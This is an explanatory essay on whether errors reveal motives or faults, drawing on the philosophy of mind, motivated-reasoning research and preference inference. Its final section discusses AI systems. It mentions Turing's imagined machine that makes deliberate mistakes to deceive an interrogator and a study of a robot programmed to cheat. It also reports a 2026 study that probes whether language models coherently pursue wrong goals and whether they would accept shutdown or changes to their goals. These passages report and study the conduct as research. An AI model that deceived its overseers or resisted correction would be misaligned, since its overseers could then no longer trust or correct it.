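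They don't explain the error itself. If we say that the boy believed 25 minus 12 was 11, we still have to explain why he believed it, even though he knows how much a quarter is worth and can probably add 11 and 12 correctly. No set of beliefs makes his step to 11 rational. Dennett concluded that we have to drop to the design stance and examine how the boy does subtraction. For instance, he may lose his place when he counts backwards.

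Stich concluded instead that ascribing beliefs can't depend on assuming rationality, because we can easily say what the boy believes while also saying that he reasoned badly. In Stich's view, we ascribe beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves. When we say the boy believes he gave the right change, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely that we had given the right change. We know that we make arithmetic errors, so the boy's error doesn't make his beliefs hard to describe, as an error we couldn't imagine making would.

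Both philosophers would explain the boy's wrong sum by how he calculates, and they disagree more about belief in general. But another of Stich's examples is harder for Dennett to explain. An astronaut knows that his craft is in an asteroid's gravitational field, and can see the asteroid through the window, but forgets to allow for its gravity when he sets the controls. We can describe this as forgetting only if we say that he still believed he was in the field when he failed to use that belief.

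Dennett sometimes took a softer position that could allow for the astronaut. In this version, we begin with a perfectly rational agent, who draws every valid conclusion from its beliefs, and then take away some of its memory or reasoning until it behaves like the person we are studying. But he worried that any limit we chose would be arbitrary, like adding a rule to chess that a game is still legal if it contains no more than *k* illegal moves.

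That worry is reasonable if we only count errors, but collected slips also have patterns. Nouns replace nouns, and familiar routines replace unfamiliar ones. A theory that predicts which errors people tend to make does more than allow for a certain number of them.

Stich's idea that we measure others against ourselves may also explain some of the appeal of hidden motives. He imagines Otto, a minor official who has to memorise a list of emergency instructions, one of which is to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. He says he had learned the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Stich says we wouldn't accept this excuse. When we can't imagine making an error ourselves, we look for secret motives or beliefs.

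However, our imagination is a poor guide to which errors people make, and an error can seem to need a secret motive simply because we don't know how common it is. Few people would expect to count "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King" at a copying machine, as Norman did. Declaring a sitting closed when you mean to open it may also seem incomprehensible until you learn how often speakers swap opposites.

### Driving to the wrong house

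The boy at the lemonade stand reasons badly, but many slips are more puzzling because they involve no bad reasoning. People write the wrong year on a cheque in early January, and someone who has just moved house may drive to the old address out of habit. On most accounts of intentional action, including Davidson's, our beliefs guide what we do by directing us towards ways of getting what we intend. Amaya argues in *Out of Habit* that slips challenge this view.

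Amaya's driver takes the wrong route home after returning the rental truck he used to move, so he can hardly be unaware that he has moved. He wants to go home and knows where home is. That desire and belief give him reason to take a different route from the one he skilfully follows.

Amaya (2021) considers two ways to defend the usual accounts, and rejects both. The first is to deny that the driver is acting with an intention, but he is trying to get home, and he steers, brakes and stops at red lights to get there. The second is to say that he has a false belief, which would make his slip a mistake. He would then have to believe throughout the journey that he still lived at the old address, yet if a passenger asked for his address at a red light, he would very probably give the new one.

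The driver's beliefs and desires can still explain part of what he does. His desire to go home explains why he is in the car and why the old routine started, but not why he took the wrong turning. Habit explains the turning, and the habit worked as it had every evening for years. So the explanation doesn't have to cite a breakdown or a hidden wish to be back in the old house.

In *The Argument from Slips*, Amaya (2015) compares his use of slips to philosophers' long-standing use of illusions to challenge the naive idea that we simply perceive things as they are. He uses slips to challenge some views of action inspired by Wittgenstein, and thinks that too much emphasis on rationality makes philosophers overlook other features of human agency. He has also argued that slips are exceptions to the widely held idea that what people intentionally do reveals what they prefer. If he is right, an observer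 can't infer the driver's preferences from his route, even though the driver drove all of it intentionally.

### Changing the motive and leaving the rest alone

All these positions allow that a motive *could* help to cause an error through some mechanism. To find out whether it did, we can ask what would have happened if the motive had been different and everything else had been the same. A motive explains an error only if changing it would have changed the error or its probability:

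$$P(\text{error}\mid do(\text{motive}),\,k)\neq P(\text{error}\mid do(\text{no motive}),\,k)$$

Here *k* stands for the conditions we hold fixed, such as how tired the speaker is. The *do* notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that we set the motive ourselves rather than just comparing people who happen to have it with people who don't.

The difference matters because a motive and an error can have a common cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the president is tired at half his sittings. When he is tired, he dreads 60 per cent of sittings and says "closed" at 3 per cent of them. When he is rested, he dreads 10 per cent and says "closed" at 1 per cent. Suppose also that the dread has no effect on what he says. He will still make the slip at about 2.7 per cent of the sittings he dreads and 1.6 per cent of the others, because he is more often tired when he dreads them.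 If he stopped dreading sittings but stayed just as tired, he would slip as often as before.

The shock experiment of 1979 was a rough version of this test, because the experimenters decided which men would expect a shock.

When we imagine removing a motive and keeping everything else the same, we can't also keep the steps by which the motive has its effect. In the toy calculation, the president's wish made the slip more likely by raising the activation of "closed". If we remove the wish, we have to let that activation fall as well, and he will then slip less often. If we keep the activation at its higher level, he will slip just as often, and we will wrongly conclude that the wish had no effect. We would make the same mistake about the lift if we asked whether it would have stopped without the passenger but assumed that the relay still cut the power.

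The two explanations therefore don't have to compete. The activations can fully explain how the president came to say "closed", and the wish can still matter because it changed one of them. But if "closed" was active only because of its meaning, the wish is irrelevant to the slip, even if the president was longing to go home.

The husband who trusts his wife passes the test, because he would read the same evidence differently if he didn't care whether she was faithful. The MIT student's power surge fails it if the surge would have hit the same word whatever the president wanted. HH, the patient who put oatmeal in his coffee, almost certainly fails it too, because we have no reason to think he would have left out the oatmeal if he had liked it less.

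A desire can affect the probability of an error without motivating it. A driver who badly wants fish will probably pay more attention as he approaches the turning for the fish shop, so he is less likely to drive home out of habit. Changing his desire therefore changes the probability of the error, but the error doesn't express or serve that desire. An observer who took it as a sign of what he wanted would wrongly conclude that he preferred to go home without fish. For a motive to explain an error, it must also make the error more likely *because* it favours the error.

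We can test this with a second change, replacing the motive with one that is just as absorbing but concerns something else. If the young man would have forgotten *aliquis* just as often while worrying about a debt, his actual worry mattered only as a distraction. If the president would have said "closed" less often when he was equally unhappy about something other than the sitting, the content of his wish made a difference.

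The climber's case passes even this stricter version of the test. He might not have let go if he had been equally upset about something at home, because the thought of letting go was what unnerved him. So the test can show that a motive contributed to an error because of what the motive was about, but it can't show that the person intended the error.

### A machine that its engineers fully understand

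Suppose engineers know every part of a machine and can predict all its outputs, including its errors. Few of the positions above support the conclusion that the machine has no beliefs or desires, even if the engineers no longer need to refer to them.

If Peters is right that purposes and causes answer different questions, a complete list of causes doesn't settle whether the machine has purposes. But on his view, we would look for purposes in what the machine does successfully and explain its errors by their causes.

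Davidson's view also allows a mental event to be a physical event that the engineers have already described. But there are no strict laws for inferring a desire from the circuits. The engineers would have to interpret the machine's behaviour as a whole and find it largely rational before they could say that a desire had caused one of its errors.

In a closely related case, Dennett imagines Martians who know so much physics that they can predict every movement a stockbroker makes as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, without thinking of him as wanting anything. But they miss a real pattern in human behaviour unless they see that countless other movements, by him or by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. So for Dennett, knowing a machine's mechanism doesn't count against its having beliefs. The machine has them if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide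 variety of its behaviour.

Dennett excludes trivial cases by requiring that ascribing beliefs and desires help us predict something we couldn't already predict. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move, but we knew that already. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, proposes a stricter condition, that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this condition if one simple mechanism already unifies everything it does. A desire ascribed to a machine to explain a single wrong answer also fails, because there is only one episode.

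Stich would tell the engineers to look inside the machine, because he thinks beliefs are internal states that help to cause behaviour. They could discover that it has no such states even if it behaves exactly as a believer would. Dennett concedes that discovering some people were puppets remotely controlled by Martians would upset our ideas about who has beliefs. This makes Stich's view hard to resist because, as he points out, the intentional stance would still predict the puppets' behaviour just as well.

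Another of Dennett's examples shows how errors can reveal a system's internal processes. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes modelled closely on those of a woman, Mary. Another, Sally, does the same things as Ruth by quite different means. The same beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three, but Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's. Sally's errors would be evidence about her program, but by Dennett's standard they would not show that she wanted anything different from Mary.

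On Stich's view, we identify beliefs by comparing them with our own. If he is right, a machine that makes errors very unlike ours may have internal states that guide everything it does, but we will have no easy way to say what those states are about.

Engineers who fully understood a machine could carry out the intervention test far more precisely than any psychologist. They could change one internal state, run the machine again and see whether it made the same error. But a loose wire would also pass the test, since fixing it would change the error. Passing shows only that a state made a difference, so the engineers would still need other grounds for calling it a desire. For example, a desire should lead to different actions when the machine has different information, and should stop driving the machine once the machine detects that it has reached the goal.

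## Why behaviour alone cannot separate motives from faults

Most people who try to explain an error can't inspect or change the internal states of the system that made it, so they have to infer what somebody wanted and what went wrong from behaviour alone, even if they have observed it many times. Psychologists spent much of the 1970s and 1980s trying to do this for errors of judgement, which are mistakes rather than slips. Some concluded that their experiments could never show whether motives or faults caused the errors.

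### Taking credit for success

People tend to take credit for their successes and, to a lesser extent, to deny responsibility for their failures. A student might put passing an exam down to ability, but blame the questions for failing one. According to Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, early researchers took it for granted that people do this because they want to think well of themselves.

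Miller and Ross (1975) and Nisbett and Ross (1980) objected that every experiment of this sort could be explained equally well without a motive. A student who has passed nearly all her exams has good reason to expect to pass the next one. If she passes, ability is the likely cause, and if she fails, something was probably unusual about the exam. She could reach the same conclusions about a stranger with the same record.

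The objection also applies to some later experiments. In 1985, Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Holt told some people that they had done well on a test of social sensitivity and others that they had done badly. Everyone then read two studies, one concluding that the test was valid and one concluding that it wasn't. Those told they had done well found the favourable study more convincing and better conducted than the others did, and judged the unfavourable one more harshly. Vanity and sour grapes could explain these judgements, but so could prior beliefs. Kunda points out that people who believe they have an ability are justified in doubting a test that indicates they lack it.

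Tetlock and Levi argued in 1982 that experiments on how people account for success and failure could not decide between the two sides, because each side could explain any result. They suggested building a precise model of how people arrive at such explanations instead. Anderson and Slusher (1986) built a two-stage model in which a motive first influences which stored knowledge a person draws on, and the person then uses that knowledge to choose an explanation.

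### Two honest people and one report

A short calculation shows how far apart two people can end up without wanting anything. A source has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. If it is reliable, it reports the truth, and if it isn't, it tosses a coin. It reports that a certain policy fails. Let *w* be the probability that a listener gave to the policy working before hearing the report. By Bayes' rule, the listener should now trust the source to this degree:

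$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{report})=\frac{0.5\,(1-w)}{0.5\,(1-w)+0.5\times 0.5}=\frac{1-w}{1.5-w}$$

Someone who gave the policy an 80 per cent chance of working now rates their trust in the source at 29 per cent, while someone who gave it 20 per cent rates theirs at 62 per cent. Both have reasoned perfectly, and both now think the policy is less likely to work than they did before, the first going from 80 per cent to 57 and the second from 20 to 8. An onlooker who saw only the two trust ratings would probably take both people for partisans who believe whatever suits them.

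The calculation doesn't rule out a motive, since the first listener may have arrived at 80 per cent by wishful thinking years ago. But the ratings can be explained without a motive, and collecting more of the same kind wouldn't show whether there was one.

### A motive that works through memory

Kunda thought the two sides had argued for so long partly because few researchers had asked *how* a wish could change a conclusion. She proposed that it does so through ordinary thinking. People who want to reach a certain conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for support, without noticing that the wish influences the search, and they reach the conclusion only if they find enough. Mele's trusting husband reasons similarly.

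This explains why people don't just believe whatever they like. In a well-known 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith had people tell someone else that a boring task was very enjoyable. These people later rated the task more favourably than others did, but gave it only 1.35 on a scale that went up to 5. They had presumably remembered a few good things about the task, but it didn't have many.

An experimenter still has to find out whether a wish influenced the search in a particular case. Kunda tried to do this in 1987 by having people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably held the same general beliefs about caffeine. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the risk as serious.

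Women who drank a lot of coffee doubted a serious risk from caffeine but not a mild one, and a wish not to be in serious danger explains the whole pattern. A critic could say instead that a woman who drinks a lot of coffee and feels well has evidence about caffeine and women that a man lacks, but would then have to explain why that evidence didn't make her doubt the mild risk too.

### News with nothing to learn from it

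Economists later faced the same difficulty. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) lists earlier experiments that tested whether people respond more strongly to good news than to bad when the news is partly informative. Three found a stronger response to good news, and five found no evidence of one. People in these experiments tend to underreact to all news, which can hide a small effect of what they want to believe. Some researchers had concluded that laziness and general caution matter much more than motives.

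Thaler solved this by giving people messages from which a perfect reasoner would learn nothing. He asked participants factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime, refugees and gun laws. For each one, they gave a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that the answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came from either a source called True News, which was always right, or one called Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants estimated how likely it was that the message came from True News.

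Imagine a participant who reads "higher". By her own estimate, the answer has an even chance of being higher, so True News had an even chance of sending this message. Fake News sends it when the answer is lower, which by her own estimate is just as likely. The message therefore tells her nothing about its source. In Thaler's model, her judgement has three parts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{True}\mid x)}{P(\text{Fake}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{Fake})}+\log\frac{P(x\mid\text{True})}{P(x\mid\text{Fake})}+\varphi\,\Delta m$$

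Here *x* is the message, Δ*m* is how much more she would like it to be true than false, and φ is how strongly such preferences influence her. The design makes the middle term zero. That term produced the whole difference in trust in the example of the two honest listeners. If φ is also zero, she should trust "higher" and "lower" equally.

About a thousand Americans took part. On nine political topics, they thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't. The standard error was 0.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect was significant for eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. On three neutral topics, people's trust fell between these two levels. Thaler found the effect again a year later with new participants. A nine-point effect is moderate. The two honest listeners differed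 by 33 points with no motive at all, and a nine-point bias would be hard to detect within a difference that large.

Thaler also used people's errors as evidence of their motives. If a wish has been distorting someone's beliefs for years, their errors will probably lean towards what they would like to be true, and they should put more trust in messages that push them further that way. Participants did trust false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them, but only on topics where Thaler expected a motive. This is one of the few cases in which an error helps to reveal a wish. It works because Thaler had independent grounds for expecting the wish, and neutral topics for comparison.

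The design rules out sensible updating much better than it rules out habit. Someone who has spent years hearing agreeable claims from people she trusts may automatically rate an agreeable claim as true, without caring what the crime figures are. Thaler found it unlikely that the results arose because people misreported their estimates or misunderstood what Fake News does. Habitual trust is harder to rule out, although it fits less well with his finding that participants also favoured news that they had done well in the experiment itself.

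### Any behaviour fits any goal

Thaler could design his experiment because he made assumptions, for instance that Republicans would rather believe what Republicans say. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn from behaviour without any such assumptions. They ask because engineers would like computer programs to work out what people want by watching them, and people don't always do what would get them what they want.

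They call everything an agent would do, in every situation it could be in, its *policy*, π. Its goal is a *reward function*, *R*, which gives a score to each action in each situation. Between the two is a *planner*, *p*, which turns a goal into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, bias and clumsiness. A planner and a goal together explain the behaviour if

$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any policy and any goal, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can produce that policy whatever the goal is. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's entire policy.

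They describe three extreme pairs that fit any behaviour, including that of the president who declared the sitting closed. In the first, he is perfectly rational. His goal gives a score of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, so he wanted to say "closed" at that moment and wanted to correct himself when the members laughed. In the second, he is perfectly anti-rational. Saying "closed" was the last thing he wanted, and he always does the last thing he wants. In the third, he is indifferent. He wants nothing, and the situation simply produces the word.

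These pairs are ridiculous, but a fourth is more troubling. Most of us would say that the president wanted to open the sitting and that his speech system occasionally swaps opposites. The fourth pair reverses both parts. He wants parliament to stay closed, but his planner nearly always picks the action that serves his goal worst, so he opens one sitting after another. On the day of the slip, the planner did not pick the worst action, and he got what he wanted. This pair predicts exactly the same words on the same days as the usual explanation. Freud's explanation also treats the slip as the moment when a wish succeeded, though Freud would not have treated all the other sittings as failures.

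A program that tried to help the president based on this fourth reading would keep parliament shut. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the danger is general. Whatever such a program does, there is some goal that fits everything the person did and under which the program's help falls short of the best possible by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

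The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data. The theory that a person always does what he least wants sounds needlessly complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the goal. Applying the planner to the goal reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Each of the three extreme pairs is that description with a few lines added. To get the indifferent president, for example, we write down everything he does and add a goal of zero. These pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one, so simplicity can't separate those two either.

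The sensible pair is probably longer than the extreme ones because it has to include how, and by how much, the person falls short of their goal. For example, people will offer more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, which is irrelevant to the price. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to specify how strong the bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The indifferent pair omits all of this because it records what people pay without dividing the amount into what they wanted and what went wrong.

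Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last part but present it as a conjecture. The other parts depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting the time a program takes to run, and requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complicated, but neither seems to solve the problem.

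Their result also bears on the calculation that runs through this whole subject, in which an error is evidence of a motive if the motive makes it more probable. To find that probability, we have to add up over all the ways the agent might work:

$$P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{goal})=\sum_{p}P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{goal},p)\,P(p)$$

The last term is how likely each planner was before we saw any behaviour. Without it, we can't calculate the sum. Anyone who says that a slip makes it twice as likely that the person had a particular wish has already assumed something about how people make mistakes.

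People constantly judge one another's wishes and errors, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include a standard for what counts as roughly rational. If Stich is right that we judge other people by comparing them with ourselves, we may draw many of these assumptions from our own case.

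### Programs that expect people to go wrong

Programs that infer goals have to include such assumptions explicitly, so we can see how each one affects the result. A common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*. They usually take the best option, and the worse an option is, the less often they take it. This is the softmax rule from the earlier calculation about "open" and "closed".

Treating errors as random noise works badly when people make the same error repeatedly. Suppose a man prefers healthy lunches to doughnuts, but noise makes him choose doughnuts one day in five. The chance that he buys doughnuts five days running is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. If he preferred doughnuts and had the same amount of noise, the chance would be 0.8⁵, or about 1 in 3. After seeing those five days, a program that assumed only noise would favour a preference for doughnuts by about a thousand to one.

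But he may have a consistent weakness. People often value a reward much less if they have to wait for it, and the value falls steeply over the first part of the wait. In one version of this idea, *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward *r* after a delay *d* has a present value of *r*/(1 + *d*). Suppose a healthy lunch is worth 10 to this man and doughnuts are worth 6. When he leaves the office, the café is eight minutes away and the doughnut shop, on the same street, is five. The lunch is worth 10/9, or about 1.1, and the doughnuts 6/6, or 1, so he sets out for lunch. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the lunch, three minutes away, is worth only 2.5, so he goes in, as he does every day.

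*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) is part of a line of work that uses programs to infer a person's preferences and biases of this kind together. If the man passed the turning for another doughnut shop to take this street, such a program could treat his route as evidence that he had meant to have lunch. But this reading depends on treating the preference he had at the office as his real goal and the one he had at the door as a bias. Someone who thought that people show what they really want when it is in front of them would say the reverse, and the man's movements couldn't show which view was right.

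Neither *noise* nor *impatience* accounts for the difficulty of working out what to do. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes a program that treats people as planners who look only a limited distance ahead, act for a while, and then plan again. The program keeps a set of guesses about a person's goal and partial plan, and extends them as it observes new actions. This lets it infer a goal from a plan that fails. If a player in a maze uses his only key on the wrong door, a program that assumes good planning would infer that he wanted whatever was behind that door. A program that assumes short-sighted planning can infer that he wanted the treasure behind the other door and didn't see that he would need the key again.

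*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) allows for three kinds of error. A person may confuse the goal with something similar in meaning, plan badly because planning takes effort, or do something unintended while carrying out a good plan. The first resembles saying "toes" for "fingers", except that the confusion affects what the person sets out to do. The second is a mistake, and the third is a slip as defined here.

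How much a program concludes from one wrong action depends heavily on how often it expects such errors. A woman puts salt in her tea. Let us say that 99 people in a hundred who reach for a jar at that point want sugar and one wants salt, and that people pick up the wrong jar 2 per cent of the time. The chance that she wanted salt is then:

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.98}{0.01\times 0.98+0.99\times 0.02}\approx 0.33$$

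If people pick up the wrong jar 10 per cent of the time, the chance that she wanted salty tea falls to about 8 per cent. If they never pick up the wrong jar, the chance is 100 per cent. Her action is the same in each case, and only the assumed error rate has changed.

Alanqary and colleagues conclude that a model of how people understand each other has to allow for such mistakes. That is very plausible, since people constantly allow for mistakes when they teach or forgive somebody. But agreement with human judgement tests only whether a program reasons as people do. If people see motives where there are only faults, as they would with Stich's forgetful official Otto, a program that matched their judgements perfectly would attribute the same motives.

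### What can break the tie

Nobody takes the anti-rational president seriously, because we make many assumptions about how people normally work. We assume that someone who corrects himself has noticed that he failed, so the president's correction is evidence that he meant to say "open". When the woman grimaces at her tea and pours it away, we assume the grimace means she dislikes it. These assumptions are reasonable, and most of them are probably true, but they aren't observations of behaviour. They also vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

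Changing people's incentives provides more evidence. Kunda describes many experiments that gave people a stronger reason to be accurate, such as expecting to justify their judgements to others. These people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, while people under time pressure relied on both more. So haste causes some errors that might look like prejudice or a wish to condemn. Other errors persisted even when people tried harder, such as the tendency to think, after an event, that it had been predictable all along. An error that persists despite an incentive may therefore be a fault that effort can't correct, but one that disappears could have come from carelessness or from a wish weaker than the new incentive.

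A more informative method is to give people opposite wishes and see whether the error changes direction. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some people to believe that introverts do better in life and others to believe that extraverts do. They then asked the participants to recall their own past behaviour. Each group was quicker to recall examples of the trait it had been led to value. This result passes the intervention test but, as with the men who expected electric shocks, it could also come from what the participants had just been thinking about.

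An experiment by Markus and Kunda in 1986 is harder to explain by recent thoughts alone. They made people feel either extremely unusual or extremely ordinary, both of which are unpleasant. People made to feel unusual were relatively quick to say that words for being ordinary described them, and the other group did the reverse. If recent thoughts were the whole explanation, people should have been quickest to accept words for the feeling they had just had. An idea does activate its opposite, but the opposite should normally be less active. A wish to escape the feeling explains much better why people were quicker to accept the opposite words.

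Even here, the experimenters assumed that people dislike feeling extremely unusual. The theorem covers behaviour under every incentive, because an offer of money or praise is another situation in which the agent acts. Changing the incentives can separate motives from faults only for someone who already has some idea of how those incentives affect people.

Two systems can behave identically but work differently, and evidence from inside them can help tell them apart. A rough example is the experiments in which people praise something they dislike and then come to like it more. Daryl Bem argued that they infer their attitude from what they said, as a stranger would. Later experiments found that the change depends on people feeling tense and having nothing else to blame the tension on. A stranger wouldn't need to feel tense to make the inference, and Kunda reports that most theorists accepted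 the finding as evidence of a motive.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a cleaner example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her two kings make a full house with the cards on the table, and only the two remaining tens can beat it. Going by the cards alone, Bob has a 1 in 990 chance of holding them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands, rather than giving up the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident betting that she will lose. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but either would lead her to call.

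If Alice is a computer program, we can read the code. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is clear in which version she wants money and in which she wants Bob, provided that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning is labelled correctly. The label alone doesn't prove that it is, and human brains don't have labels. But we could check by changing her cards and then Bob's manner, and seeing which change affects the estimate.

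The reversed explanation also becomes harder to defend once we can read the code. Anyone who thinks the first Alice wants to lose, and always acts against her own wishes, should be able to point to the step that reverses her wish, and the program has no such step. It also has no line that mentions wanting money, so her liking for money, if she has one, consists of calling when the number is high.

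## Consistent and inconsistent errors in AI systems

Alice's program could lose a hand because a chip overheated, or because its method of estimating her chances was poor. Turing (1950) drew this distinction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to answer the claim that machines can't make mistakes. An *error of functioning* occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently than designed. An *error of conclusion* occurs when a machine outputs something false, which it can do without any fault. For example, a machine that generalises from past observations will sometimes generalise wrongly.

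By this definition, most of the errors people notice in language models are errors of conclusion. A *language model* is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. When it gives the wrong date for a battle, the computer has normally done every multiplication correctly. Chance may also have contributed, because the program usually draws each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, much as in the softmax calculation for "open" and "closed". But the designers added this randomness on purpose, so an unlucky draw isn't a machine fault, whereas the MIT student's power surge would be.

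Developers choose how to train a model, though, not its individual answers. A model they trained to be truthful can output something false, contrary to their intentions, without any part of it failing. Calling this an error of conclusion rules out a hardware fault, but leaves open whether the model produced the false answer by chance during sampling, had learned something false, or was aiming at the false answer.

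Two of Turing's examples suggest that the consistency of an error may not show whether it has a purpose. One is a machine that does nothing but type "0 = 1" over and over, which is a perfectly consistent error with no purpose. The other is a machine playing his imitation game, in which an interrogator asks typed questions to tell a machine from a person. Perfect arithmetic would reveal the machine, so its program makes it get sums wrong in order to confuse the interrogator, and these errors need to look haphazard.

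In Turing's sample conversation, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, so it could be the machine's strategy, a person's poor arithmetic or a slip by Turing himself.

### A robot that cheats

People readily see intentions in some machine errors and not in others. In *No Fair!!* (2010), Short, Hart and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot at Yale University. Hart describes three conditions in the lecture slides *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. In the control condition, the robot simply played 20 rounds. In the second, it cheated on three rounds by announcing that it had won when it had lost. In the third, it looked at the other player's hand and then changed its own gesture to the winning one.

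People who played against either cheating robot rated the game as less fair and honest. They tended to take the false announcement for a malfunction, but the changed gesture led them to think the robot intended to cheat.

The experimenters had programmed both behaviours, so neither was a malfunction. Both also favoured the robot every time, so people can't have been judging only by whether its errors consistently favoured it. The changed gesture may have looked more deliberate because it depended on what the other player had just done. A faulty arm that jumped at random from a losing gesture to one of the other two would win only half the time, and three times running only one time in eight. A false announcement is easier to put down to the robot's poor vision.

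According to a summary in the research grant database Grantome, the group's later research found that people respond selectively to cheating rather than to any movement that changes the outcome. The researchers suggest that robots trigger a specialised cheating detector in people. If so, a machine without intentions could trigger the detector, and people's confidence that the machine meant to cheat would be poor evidence of intent.

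### Measuring how consistent the errors are

Researchers can put the same question to a language model many times, whereas they could not have had the Austrian president open the same sitting repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated questioning in *The Hot Mess of AI* to find out whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving in ways that serve no goal. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

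Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error on each question into two parts. *Bias* is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and *variance* measures how far its separate answers scatter around that average:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues keep one trained model and vary only the random draws and, on some tests, the worked examples it sees before the question. They then calculate what share of the total error comes from variance:

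$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The sums run over all questions *i* in a test. A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors on every attempt, and a score of 1 means its errors disappear when its answers are averaged.

The squared-error version is the easiest to work through. Suppose a question has four options, and we write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. A wrong answer differs from the right one in two places, so its squared error is 2. A model that picks the same wrong option ten times out of ten has a squared bias of 2, no variance and a score of 0.

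Suppose another model picks the right option four times and each of the three wrong ones twice. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), while the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared bias is therefore 0.6² + 3 × 0.2², or 0.48. Six wrong answers in ten give an average error of 1.2, which leaves 0.72 for the variance. The score is 0.72/1.2, or 0.6.

| Ten answers to one question | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
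|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong option ten times | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Right four times, each wrong option twice | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Right four times, the same wrong option six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Right nine times, one wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last row shows how the score can mislead. If we asked this model the question a thousand times and it gave the same wrong answer a hundred times, it would still score 0.9. When all the wrong answers to a question are the same, the score is 1 minus the error rate.

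A high score on this measure shows that an error is occasional, not that it lacks a motive. The president in the earlier toy calculation scores 0.98 without a wish to go home and 0.95 with one, even though the wish caused about 62 per cent of the reluctant presidents' slips.

### What the tests found

The tests included multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and programming problems from real software projects (SWE-bench). Other questions covered subjects such as the models' own survival and whether they would accept changes to their goals. Answers to these counted as correct if they matched the safety properties researchers wanted. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Qwen3 model. They normally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For science and general knowledge, they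 used ten sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set.

For the programming problems, the researchers calculated bias and variance from which automatic checks each attempt passed. For most of the multiple-choice results, they used a probability-based measure instead of squared error, but squared error showed the same patterns.

Errors became less consistent on every kind of task as models wrote more reasoning or took more actions. Models tend to reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

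Hägele and colleagues suggest that small random deviations build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 10 per cent over ten steps and 63 per cent over a hundred. Noise similarly made Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network drift towards making tea. But Hägele and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and one of their results complicates it. When they used the setting that allows a model to reason for longer, most models' errors became slightly more consistent. Perhaps some attempts run long because they have already gone wrong.

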